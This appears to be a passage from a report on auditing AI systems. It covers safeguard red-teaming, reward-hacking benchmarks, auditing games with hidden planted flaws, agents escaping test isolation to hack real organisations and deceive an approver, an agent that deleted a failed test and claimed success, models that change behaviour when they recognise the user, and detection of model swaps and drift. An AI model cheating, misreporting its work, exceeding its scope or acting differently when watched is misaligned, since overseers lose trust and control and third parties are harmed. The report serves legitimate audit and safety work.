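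Other results hint at a modest benefit. The difference on the cell task narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended regularly. That second comparison is less reliable because it drops people after randomisation. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

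These figures measure what novices achieved with the models, which may be much less than the models make possible. Four in ten participants with model access never uploaded an image for analysis, and heavier users did no better on the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since a more skilled user or better tools might achieve more. But the trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

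The finding may also not hold for newer models. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and a newer model might not. By December 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2, and only another trial can show how much it would help a novice. Two funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, which bears on the trial's independence, though the funders had no authority over the design.

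### Government tests before release

Few auditors could get the access that government institutes have. AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. In November 2025, AISI reported on alignment tests that included a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. As a trusted partner, AISI can switch off a developer's filters. Until mid-2026, it routinely did so in its cyber tests and gave the models open internet access.

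AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into over many steps. In 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested, and the second to complete one of these simulated attacks from start to finish. The filters were off during the test, so the result shows what the model can do, not how much risk the public product poses.

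The institutes depend on developers for this access, except when a model's weights are public. In July 2026 AISI and the US institute assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models in cyber ability.

### Do the safeguards hold?

This test uses the production version, with every safeguard in place. The auditor writes down which outputs the safeguards must prevent and how much skill and time the imagined attacker has. Testers with the same skill and time then try to get the prohibited outputs, and the auditor records how many attempts succeed and how long the first success takes. As in other tests of refusals, the auditor should also include harmless requests.

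Safeguards can nearly always be bypassed, so the most useful test result is often how much effort a bypass takes. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government announced that AISI's testers could get round the safeguards of every system they had tried. But the time they needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. That much expert work would probably deter casual misusers, but not a determined group.

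A model that rarely fails on a single attempt can still be likely to fail when someone keeps trying. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once with GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, which raises the chance, and some requests may never work, which lowers it. An auditor should therefore test repeated attempts by the same person directly.

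The choice of testers matters at least as much. Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of 26 models, and only 1,179 succeeded even once. An auditor who hired five of these contestants at random would have had about a 22% chance of picking none who had succeeded, and might then have reported that the safeguards held.

If a model's weights are public, the auditor also has to consider that people may alter it. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that it might not last if someone trained the model further.

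### Does it behave acceptably when acting alone?

An agent can cause harm even when its user has asked for nothing wrong. To test for this, the auditor repeatedly gives the agent an ordinary task in a setting that contains an improper shortcut and measures how often the agent takes the shortcut.

Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of this kind for reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task while defeating its purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one of them, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The models differed enormously:

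| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but small gaps could be, since the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is spread among them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated 4% of the time in all of them. The difference would matter a great deal to a bank whose work resembled that one scenario. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so a deployer can check how a model did in the ones most like its own work.

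Gray Swan's researchers wrote the 25 scenarios rather than drawing them at random from the work that people give to agents, so it is hard to say what they represent. The 62.8% figure is not the share of customers' tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat. It is better to treat the figures as a comparison of models under temptation. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how natural the temptations are. The company pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

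*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of the sessions contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests. These rates describe real work, but they count different behaviours from Gray Swan's and cover whichever models people happened to use.

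Rates also depend on the instructions. In the study by Kouremetis, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight of the 22 models still got some passes by cheating. Four cheated more with an anti-cheating instruction than without one, but each model had only 23 runs per version of the instructions, so some of those increases may be due to chance. The bank's auditor could add a test with a stricter version of the bank's instructions to see whether the bank could easily do better.

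A good score on one kind of misbehaviour may not carry over to another. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's test. Two months earlier, AISI had reported that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely in simulations than previous OpenAI models to attempt unauthorised attacks on software that others rely on. OpenAI may have fixed the problem between versions, but both results could equally be true of the same model, since an agent that rarely cheats on office tasks could still go too far in a hacking exercise.

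Evaluators also have to decide what counts as cheating. AISI counts any action that goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule, and uses a language model to search the transcripts for such actions. It treats the rates it finds as lower limits, because the model may miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by planting shortcuts in the tasks and using software that reliably detects when an agent takes one. This method doesn't count any shortcuts the designers didn't plant.

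### Testing the auditors

One can also test auditors by training a model to have a hidden flaw and seeing which auditors find it without being told what it is. The tester already knows the right answer, as Vohra and Ravikiran did when they planted disparities in their fairness tests.

Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025, in which four teams investigated the same model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's flaw. Developers often train a language model using a second model, called a reward model, which scores its answers. The researchers taught their language model about roughly 50 supposed biases in reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes or for needless decimal places, and trained it to exploit them and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor might easily notice the odd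 recipes, but it was hard to work out the single aim behind dozens of unrelated quirks.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, a team with the weights and training data discovered the aim, and a team that could only send requests did not. Requests did sometimes reveal something about the biases, in 1.2% of samples when researchers had the model write the user's side of a conversation and in 11.4% with another technique. In the replication by Sheshadri and colleagues, which used a different base model, both techniques almost always failed. The replicators did find a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited a bias, but they had no teams of auditors, so they couldn't say whether spotting that pattern would have led anyone to the aim.

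*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test than one model with one flaw. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 flaws planted in one of four ways. The flaws included flattery, secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, and the researchers trained every model not to admit its flaw when asked. The auditor was an AI agent that could talk to each model, use tools and then submit up to ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the planted flaw.

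With conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to just over 50%. These tools used another model to write a wide variety of prompts, ran them, and showed the agent the answers. This helped most with flaws that appear only in certain situations. One model gave excessive praise to people who seemed to work for Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so an auditor who never mentioned Anthropic would have missed this.

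Tools for inspecting the models' internal activity gave mixed results. One raised detection of opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88% in one group of models, but on average these tools did worse than the best black-box ones. This seems to conflict with the 2025 game, where deeper access was decisive. One likely reason is that the agent, unlike the best-equipped human team, had no training data to search. Another is that it used its tools badly, often giving up on a productive one after five or ten tries or drawing the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Skilled people might get more from the same access.

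Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a real audit report that listed ten suspected flaws, nine of them imaginary, would be of little use to the bank. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. How often the agent found a planted flaw depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it, so neither 37% nor 50% can be taken as the detection rate for accidental flaws.

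Even a rough detection rate helps readers interpret an audit that finds no flaws. Suppose one model in five has a serious hidden flaw, and an auditor's method finds half of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model has a flaw falls from 20% to 11%. If the method found 90% of flaws, the chance would fall to about 2%. An auditor who reports finding nothing should also report how well the same method has detected planted flaws, or state that this has not been tested.

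The same approach works for graders that read an agent's logs. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test of this kind from Meta, which used 169 logs of AI agents doing research. In 41 of the logs the agent had really cheated, and researchers had inserted cheating into the other 128. A typical log contained a single cheating command among hundreds of normal ones. Claude Opus 5 was best at identifying the exact commands, with an F1 score of about 65 out of 100, and most models scored below 53. Some flagged many innocent commands, and others missed most of the cheating. An auditor who relies on a model to read logs should plant a few known cases among them and count how many the model finds.

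### Preventing harm during a test

A safety test can itself cause harm. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into real companies. Several of these cases happened during cybersecurity tests with faulty isolation.

Isolation that works as designed may still be inadequate if the design allows agents too much access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world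 harm.

Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. Some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs weren't independent, and nine in 43 isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 does this. AISI had also set up some runs incorrectly, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. But this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also exceeded their scope in some runs where they had the right instructions.

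The activity began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring first flagged it on July 28. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

Before starting, an auditor should try to reach the outside world from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. If the agent needs the internet, the auditor should allow only the sites the task requires. Someone has to watch the test as it runs and have the authority to stop it. The auditor should tell the agent what is out of bounds, but the results from Kouremetis are a good reason not to rely on instructions alone. The environment should contain no real passwords or personal details. In an earlier AISI experiment, an agent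 inside a closed test environment identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it.

These checks matter for ordinary products as well as for hacking tests. If the bank's assistant can submit loan applications, the auditor must make sure the test copy is connected to a dummy version of the bank's systems. Otherwise, a test with an invented borrower could lead to a real loan, or put a refusal on the credit record of a real person with the same name.

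## Checking which system was tested and how long the result holds

The test copy of the bank's assistant and the copy that customers use may request a model by the same identifier and still get different systems. An audit result describes the system that the identifier returned on the day of the test, so the auditor has to record enough for someone else to check later whether the result still applies.

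### What to record

In ordinary software security, a warning about a flaw names the affected versions, and anyone can check whether they have one of them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that the name of a hosted AI model gives no such assurance, because the provider can change the weights, instructions, filters or hardware behind it without changing the name. An auditor of the loan assistant should record at least the following:

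| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Identifier requested, with its date if it has one | A general name may move to a newer model |
| Version named in each reply | It may reveal that the provider redirected the request |
| Date, time, region and account | Providers often release a change to some users first |
| Full text of the instructions | One added line can change the recommendations |
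| Tools and the data they return | The model may be working from a different account history |
| Settings, including any left at the default | Defaults can differ between versions |
| Filters, as far as the bank and provider will describe them | A new filter can block answers that the model still writes |
| Grading instructions and scoring rules | A change in the grading can look like a change in the system |

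Some providers return more detail than a version name. OpenAI's older interface attaches a code to each reply, called a system fingerprint, meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 11,600 of these codes for each of six model names between March and May 2026, always sending the same request with the same settings. The identifier gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated version meant to stay fixed, returned 163 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 8.4% of replies. The fewest for any of the six names was 37. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, so a new one might mean only that a different server answered. The company is also phasing out the code, and its newer interface doesn't include it.

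A better record would be a signature that the provider can't easily fake. Secure hardware can sign each reply together with a code computed from the exact weights and settings, so any change to them changes the code. This method, called attestation, requires the provider's cooperation, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that the infrastructure to do it at commercial scale does not yet exist. For now, auditors mostly have to work out from the replies whether they are still testing the same system.

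### Testing whether two services return the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to a trusted copy of the model and to the service being checked, then tests whether replies from the two sources differ more from each other than replies from the same source do.

Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match, on average, at 30 of their first 50 tokens. Two replies from the service also match at 30 on average, but a reply from the copy and a reply from the service match at only 24. The measure of difference is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. To see whether chance could produce a difference this large, the auditor shuffles all the replies into two random piles, recalculates the measure, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 12 or more, the two sources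 probably differ.

This test detected changes such as compressed weights 77.4% of the time in the median case, using about ten replies to each of 25 prompts. In summer 2024, it showed that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models produced different output from the weights Meta had released.

Newer tests need less text. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one based on models' tendency to favor certain answers when asked to choose at random. Suppose the official service picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 tries, while a reseller's version picks it in 20 of 50. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with the counts expected if both services behaved alike, gives a p-value of about 0.005. The full test combines five such questions, asked 50 times each. For the four claimed models examined most closely, it was right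 more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than $0.05 per audit. Building the reference record costs up to about $1 more, but the auditor can reuse it.

A different result does not prove that the reseller swapped the model. Miao and colleagues found that a changed setting or instruction could also trigger an alarm, more easily for some models than for others. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to accuse the reseller of fraud, but less to the bank's auditor, who needs to know about any change to the system they tested.

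Model swapping is harder to detect when it affects only some replies. A provider could save money by sending one request in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings, such as a higher temperature, tend to make all the replies more surprising, so the test first adjusts for any shift shared by the whole batch. It then counts the replies that are still far more surprising than expected.

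With 200 requests, the test caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. It wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. An adapted version of the 2024 test, calibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings, caught none of the 10% substitutions it was tried on. But in one trial, *API-TAIL* never caught a 10% substitution by the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests. It also needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't check a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

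Passing one of these tests is therefore weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the 2024 test on unofficial resellers and flagged one reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, but warned that a pass does not certify that a reseller is serving the right model. A dishonest service could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. This switching is hard to detect from outputs alone, as are the falsified responses discussed earlier. Mixing the test questions with ordinary requests from several accounts makes them harder to recognise.

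### A fairness audit repeated after a year

These tests can show that a system has changed, but someone has to repeat the audit to learn whether its findings still hold. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, did this with a correspondence experiment in which models acted as venture capital investors. Each model read a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much.

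The founders differed only in their university, their name and the pronouns that went with it. Facchini used 36 names, signalling two genders and six ethnic or national origins. Half of the profiles listed an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) and half a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). This gave 216 profiles. Facchini ran each one 25 times per model for each pitch, which took 5,400 calls. The experiment ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 and used 248,400 calls in total. The last round used six different pitches.

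By September 2026, Facchini could retest only one of the four original models, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, under its identifier. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used.

In the first round, GPT-4.1 invested 0.47 standard deviations (about €17,000) more in founders from elite universities. A year later, this premium had fallen to 0.37 standard deviations (about €13,000). A premium of 0.30 standard deviations for founders with French names, compared with white American ones, had disappeared, and the penalties for attending a Chinese or British university instead of an American one had shrunk.

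Replies about the same name tend to resemble each other, so a stricter test treats the 36 names, rather than the 5,400 calls, as the sample. It also corrects for testing nine effects. No single change is significant on this test, though the fall in the elite premium is significant if all the calls are treated as independent. The nine changes are significant when tested together (p = 0.005), because several moderate changes at once can be unlikely even when each could easily be chance. An auditor could therefore say that GPT-4.1's pattern of bias had changed, but could not say with confidence which effects had.

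Five weeks later, GPT-4.1's elite premium was 0.38, almost the same as in September, which suggests that the earlier fall was more than day-to-day noise. Other models were less steady: over the same period, Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17. Within a single run, GPT-5.6 Sol's premium rose from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not measure how much each model's premium normally varies, and a change of 0.10 over a year is smaller than these swings.

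The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across models from five companies. It was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of six pitches and six models, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini used the premium as a test case because it was large and common, and does not argue that it is unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic.

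The replacement models showed the bias in different forms. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the elite founders' advantage fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who compared only the amounts that funded founders received would have reported an improvement.

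Facchini explains these results with a theory of "evidence anchoring", in which a whole class of models can share a bias, perhaps because they learn from similar data, but an audit result applies only to one model on one date. If the theory is right, testing several successive models for the same bias would produce a longer-lasting finding than testing one. However, Facchini developed the theory and three of the four hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds can't confirm it. Facchini made only one prediction before collecting the data that tested it, that the premium would be positive for every pitch, and three combinations did not meet it.

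The theory may also not apply to other biases. In the hiring experiments described earlier, an older model favoured white names, while newer ones showed no racial gap or favoured Black names, so an auditor who assumed that the bias would persist across models would have been wrong.

The study also shows why records matter. Facchini had saved every prompt in 2025 and could confirm that the 2026 prompts were identical, so a change in wording did not cause the shift. But the 2025 software did not save the name of the model that answered. Billing records support the identities of the other three models, but those for GPT-4.1 no longer exist, so the only evidence that it answered in the first round is the code that requested it.

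### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can go out of date. Version drift occurs when a provider changes how it serves a model but keeps the same model and identifier. For example, Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights. Product drift occurs when a provider replaces, redirects or withdraws the model behind an identifier. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A bank that had just audited the older model could have kept using its name without realising that a different model was processing its requests.

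GPT-4.1's change could have been version drift or a silent replacement. Drift is the natural explanation when the identifier is dated, and OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can affect outputs. But auditors can't rule out a silent replacement from the replies alone.

Facchini also read the public documents and contracts of the companies that served the tested models, to see how much warning they promise before retiring one:

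| Company | Stated notice for standard models | Notice given for a tested model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Google | None stated | About 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Not yet retired (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

In both cases where Facchini could compare the notice a company promised with the notice it gave, the company gave half of what it had promised. OpenAI announced GPT-4.1's retirement in October 2026 and will shut the model down on January 14, 2027. All of these periods are much shorter than the year for which New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool.

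The companies can also edit the documentation that contains the promises, and none of the public contracts guarantees a stable model. The bank might negotiate better terms privately. One person classified the documents with help from a language model, so a second reader might disagree on some points, but the notice periods are easy to check.

Even long notice of a model's retirement would not warn the bank about version drift, because a filter or server can change at any time without a dated announcement. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware avoids both problems because it decides when the model changes.

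### When the answer depends on who is asking

An unchanged system can also treat an auditor differently from a customer. In *user awareness in frontier models*, a study for Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers, and another quarter were invented people with the same employers. The rest were celebrities and ordinary Americans. The identity appeared in places where coding assistants often find it, such as an email address and a memory file.

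The tasks had nothing to do with the user. Models predicted their own choices in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard questions, graded an answer, or responded to a request that might be harmful. With the well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. Its overall refusal rate did not change.

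Some individuals had much larger effects. Claude was suspicious of borderline requests 7.3 percentage points less often when they seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more often when they seemed to come from the linguist Emily Bender. In a narrower test of 24 models from several companies, Askell's identity lowered the confidence of 22, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount.

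Reading the models' reasoning would rarely have revealed this. In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of the cases examined. Some older models mentioned it much more often, but most of the newest ones still changed their behaviour while hardly mentioning it.

Invented employees of AI organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so a work address might also matter for most auditors, who are not famous. A shift of one or two points could look like drift if the auditor used a company account for the first audit and a personal one for the next. The auditor can measure the effect by submitting some cases under two identities.

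Researchers disagree about what else to do. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study, objects that sampling ordinary use "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

Both are right about different kinds of failure. A random sample of the bank's conversations shows how the assistant treats real customers, whose requests don't look like tests. But random samples seldom contain rare failures, and any failure in the sample has already reached a customer. Deliberate tests are better at finding rare failures early. The auditor can use the sample to check the tests by resubmitting real requests in the test environment and comparing the failure rates. If the assistant fails on 6% of those requests in real use but 2% in the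 test environment, the test is not reproducing how it behaves with customers.

### When to test again

The simplest schedule is a fixed one, such as an annual audit. It is easy to budget for and write into a contract, but the provider's changes won't follow it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked changes in 189 services for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, only about 42% of services would go a year without one.

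Services varied widely around that average. Almost all the suspected changes affected open-weight models run by hosting companies, and none affected the 19 OpenAI services, so a single interval would be too long for some services and needlessly short for others. The lack of suspected changes at OpenAI doesn't contradict Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, because the monitoring ended in 2025 and the change could have come later.

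An event-triggered schedule repeats the audit when something changes. Facchini recommends treating a retirement notice, a redirection or a new system fingerprint as a trigger. The first two are sensible, but one model name had 163 fingerprints in two months, so an auditor who used the third would be retesting constantly. Changes the bank makes itself, such as new instructions or a new tool, should also count as triggers.

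This schedule works only if someone knows about the event that should trigger a retest. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Nobody detected the faults for weeks, so Anthropic could not have announced them during that time and triggered a retest.

Continuous checks can catch unannounced changes, and they have become cheap. Chauvin and colleagues estimated that their hourly check would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the 2024 test of model equality. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the token probabilities that the check needs.

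*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only a model's text output. The researchers look for prompts where the model's first word is split almost evenly between two options, even at temperature zero. For example, it might answer "blue" about half the time and "green" the other half. A tiny change to the model can make it stop giving one of those answers. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per service per year.

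An alarm of this kind says nothing about whether the assistant's loan recommendations have changed. For that, the bank can run a small version of the audit every week. Suppose the assistant failed on 20 of 500 prompts (4%) in the original audit, and one week it fails on 40 of 500 similar prompts (8%). The combined failure rate is 6%, so the usual test for comparing two rates gives

$$z = \frac{0.08 - 0.04}{\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94 \times \left(\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{500}\right)}} \approx 2.66$$

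This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008, so the rise would be significant if this were the only check. But a bank that makes 52 weekly checks with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time should expect two or three false alarms a year, even if nothing changes. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 52, or about 0.001, so the rise is no longer significant.

The bank can measure the original failure rate more precisely. If the first audit had used 2,000 prompts and found the same 4%, the p-value would be about 0.0002 and the rise would pass the stricter threshold. Alternatively, the bank can treat the p-value of 0.008 as a reason to run a larger test on new prompts, and draw conclusions only from that test.

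Slow deterioration needs another approach because each week may look normal on its own. Chauvin and colleagues suggested in 2025 that control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, might help. One kind keeps a running total of failures above the expected number. If the assistant's failure rate rose to 6%, it would fail about 30 times a week instead of 20, which could easily be chance. After eight weeks, the running total would be about 80, whereas chance alone would rarely take it past 25. This works only if the bank knows the normal rate accurately, because any error in that rate also adds up every week.

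When a change is confirmed, the auditor has to decide how much of the audit to repeat. A new model calls for a full audit, but a new filter might require only the safety tests and a check for extra refusals. The provider may not say what changed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes in 2025, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Without an explanation, the auditor should rerun a sample of the fairness, accuracy and safety tests, then repeat in full any part where the results have changed.

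## What audits cost and how long they take

A bank that repeats part of an audit after every confirmed change to its assistant pays for that work each time. Published costs range from less than $2,000 for an audit of one hiring tool to a maximum of $1.75 million for the Upstart audit, and most of these figures exclude the cost of much of the work.

### What the money pays for

Most audits need staff with several kinds of expertise. Relman Colfax, for example, needed machine-learning specialists and a statistician as well as its own lawyers to audit Upstart's model. Auditors seldom publish what their staff cost, but one nonprofit's budget gives a rough idea. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote audits of frontier AI companies. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent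 safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI wants $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per employee per year, including rent and all other expenses. AVERI doesn't conduct audits itself, so an auditing firm's costs could be quite different.

Auditors also pay for expert graders and for using the model. They need computers to run the tests, and testing AI agents can take substantial computing power. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes software that cut the time for such tests from weeks to hours by running them on hundreds of virtual machines at once.

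Access to confidential material adds security and legal costs that an ordinary black-box test avoids. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists precautions from other industries, including document-review rooms, escorts, background checks and confidentiality agreements. Legal disputes also take time. For *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 17 people involved in New York City's hiring-tool audits. Some said that confidentiality agreements between employers and software vendors had kept necessary data from auditors, and that arguments with vendors over data had made audits longer.

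Totals for the cost of an audit rarely include the time the audited company's staff spend on it. During the review of the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers who were still investigating it. Other OpenAI staff had to collect and explain the data. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate an evaluation and use standard terms to spend less time negotiating.

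### Five documented cases

Few auditors publish prices, but Bias Audit USA, a small firm, charges $1,950 to audit one hiring tool under New York City's law and $3,950 for two or three. In a guide on the firm's website, *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, Langley (2026) also estimates that large firms commonly charge tens of thousands of dollars for complex work. That estimate comes from a competitor and is hard to check. At $100 an hour, $1,950 buys less than 20 hours of work, which may be enough to calculate a few ratios from clean records, but not to investigate why a ratio is low.

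The other cases cover very different work:

| Case | What it covered | Time | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring-tool audit | One tool's results by race and sex | Not stated | $1,950 (seller's published price) |
| Upstart monitorship | Fair-lending tests of a credit model and its updates, with four public reports | About 40 months | Up to $1.75 million (limit in the contract) |
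| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 21,730 agent runs, using nine models and nine benchmarks | Not stated | About $40,000 (researchers' total) |
| METR's pre-release test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 170 software and research tasks, plus checks on whether the results understated the model's ability | Two weeks | Not stated (METR took no payment) |
| METR and Redwood's review at OpenAI | Seven questions about one incident | Six days on site | About $400,000 of free model use (METR's estimate) |

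The dollar figures can't be ranked because they cover different things. Upstart's limit includes years of work by lawyers and statisticians, while the OpenAI figure includes no staff. Three people working for six days would cost about $32,000 at AVERI's rate, and the free model use was worth about 12 times as much. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, and OpenAI eventually let the team process up to 400 million tokens a minute.

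In other reviews, staff probably cost more than model use. METR's review of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, which would cost roughly $250,000 at the same rate.

### A budget for expert grading

An auditor of the bank's public adviser might have two experts grade each of 1,000 answers. At ten minutes per answer, the work takes

$$1{,}000 \times 2 \times 10 \text{ minutes} = 20{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 333 \text{ hours}$$

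At $100 an hour, having two experts review every answer costs $33,300 and takes each of them about four weeks of full-time work. If they disagree on 12% of the answers and a third expert settles those, the audit needs another 20 hours, which costs $2,000.

The time per answer is the least certain part of this budget. If each answer took two hours, which is plausible given the experience of journalists in the EBU and BBC study, the two experts would need 4,000 hours and cost $400,000. The auditor should time the experts on 20 or 30 answers before agreeing on a price.

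Using a model as the main grader would save most of this money. If the two experts checked only 200 of the 1,000 answers, at ten minutes each, they would cost about $6,700. But the auditor would know the grader's error rates less precisely, so the corrected failure rate would be less certain.

### A budget for model use

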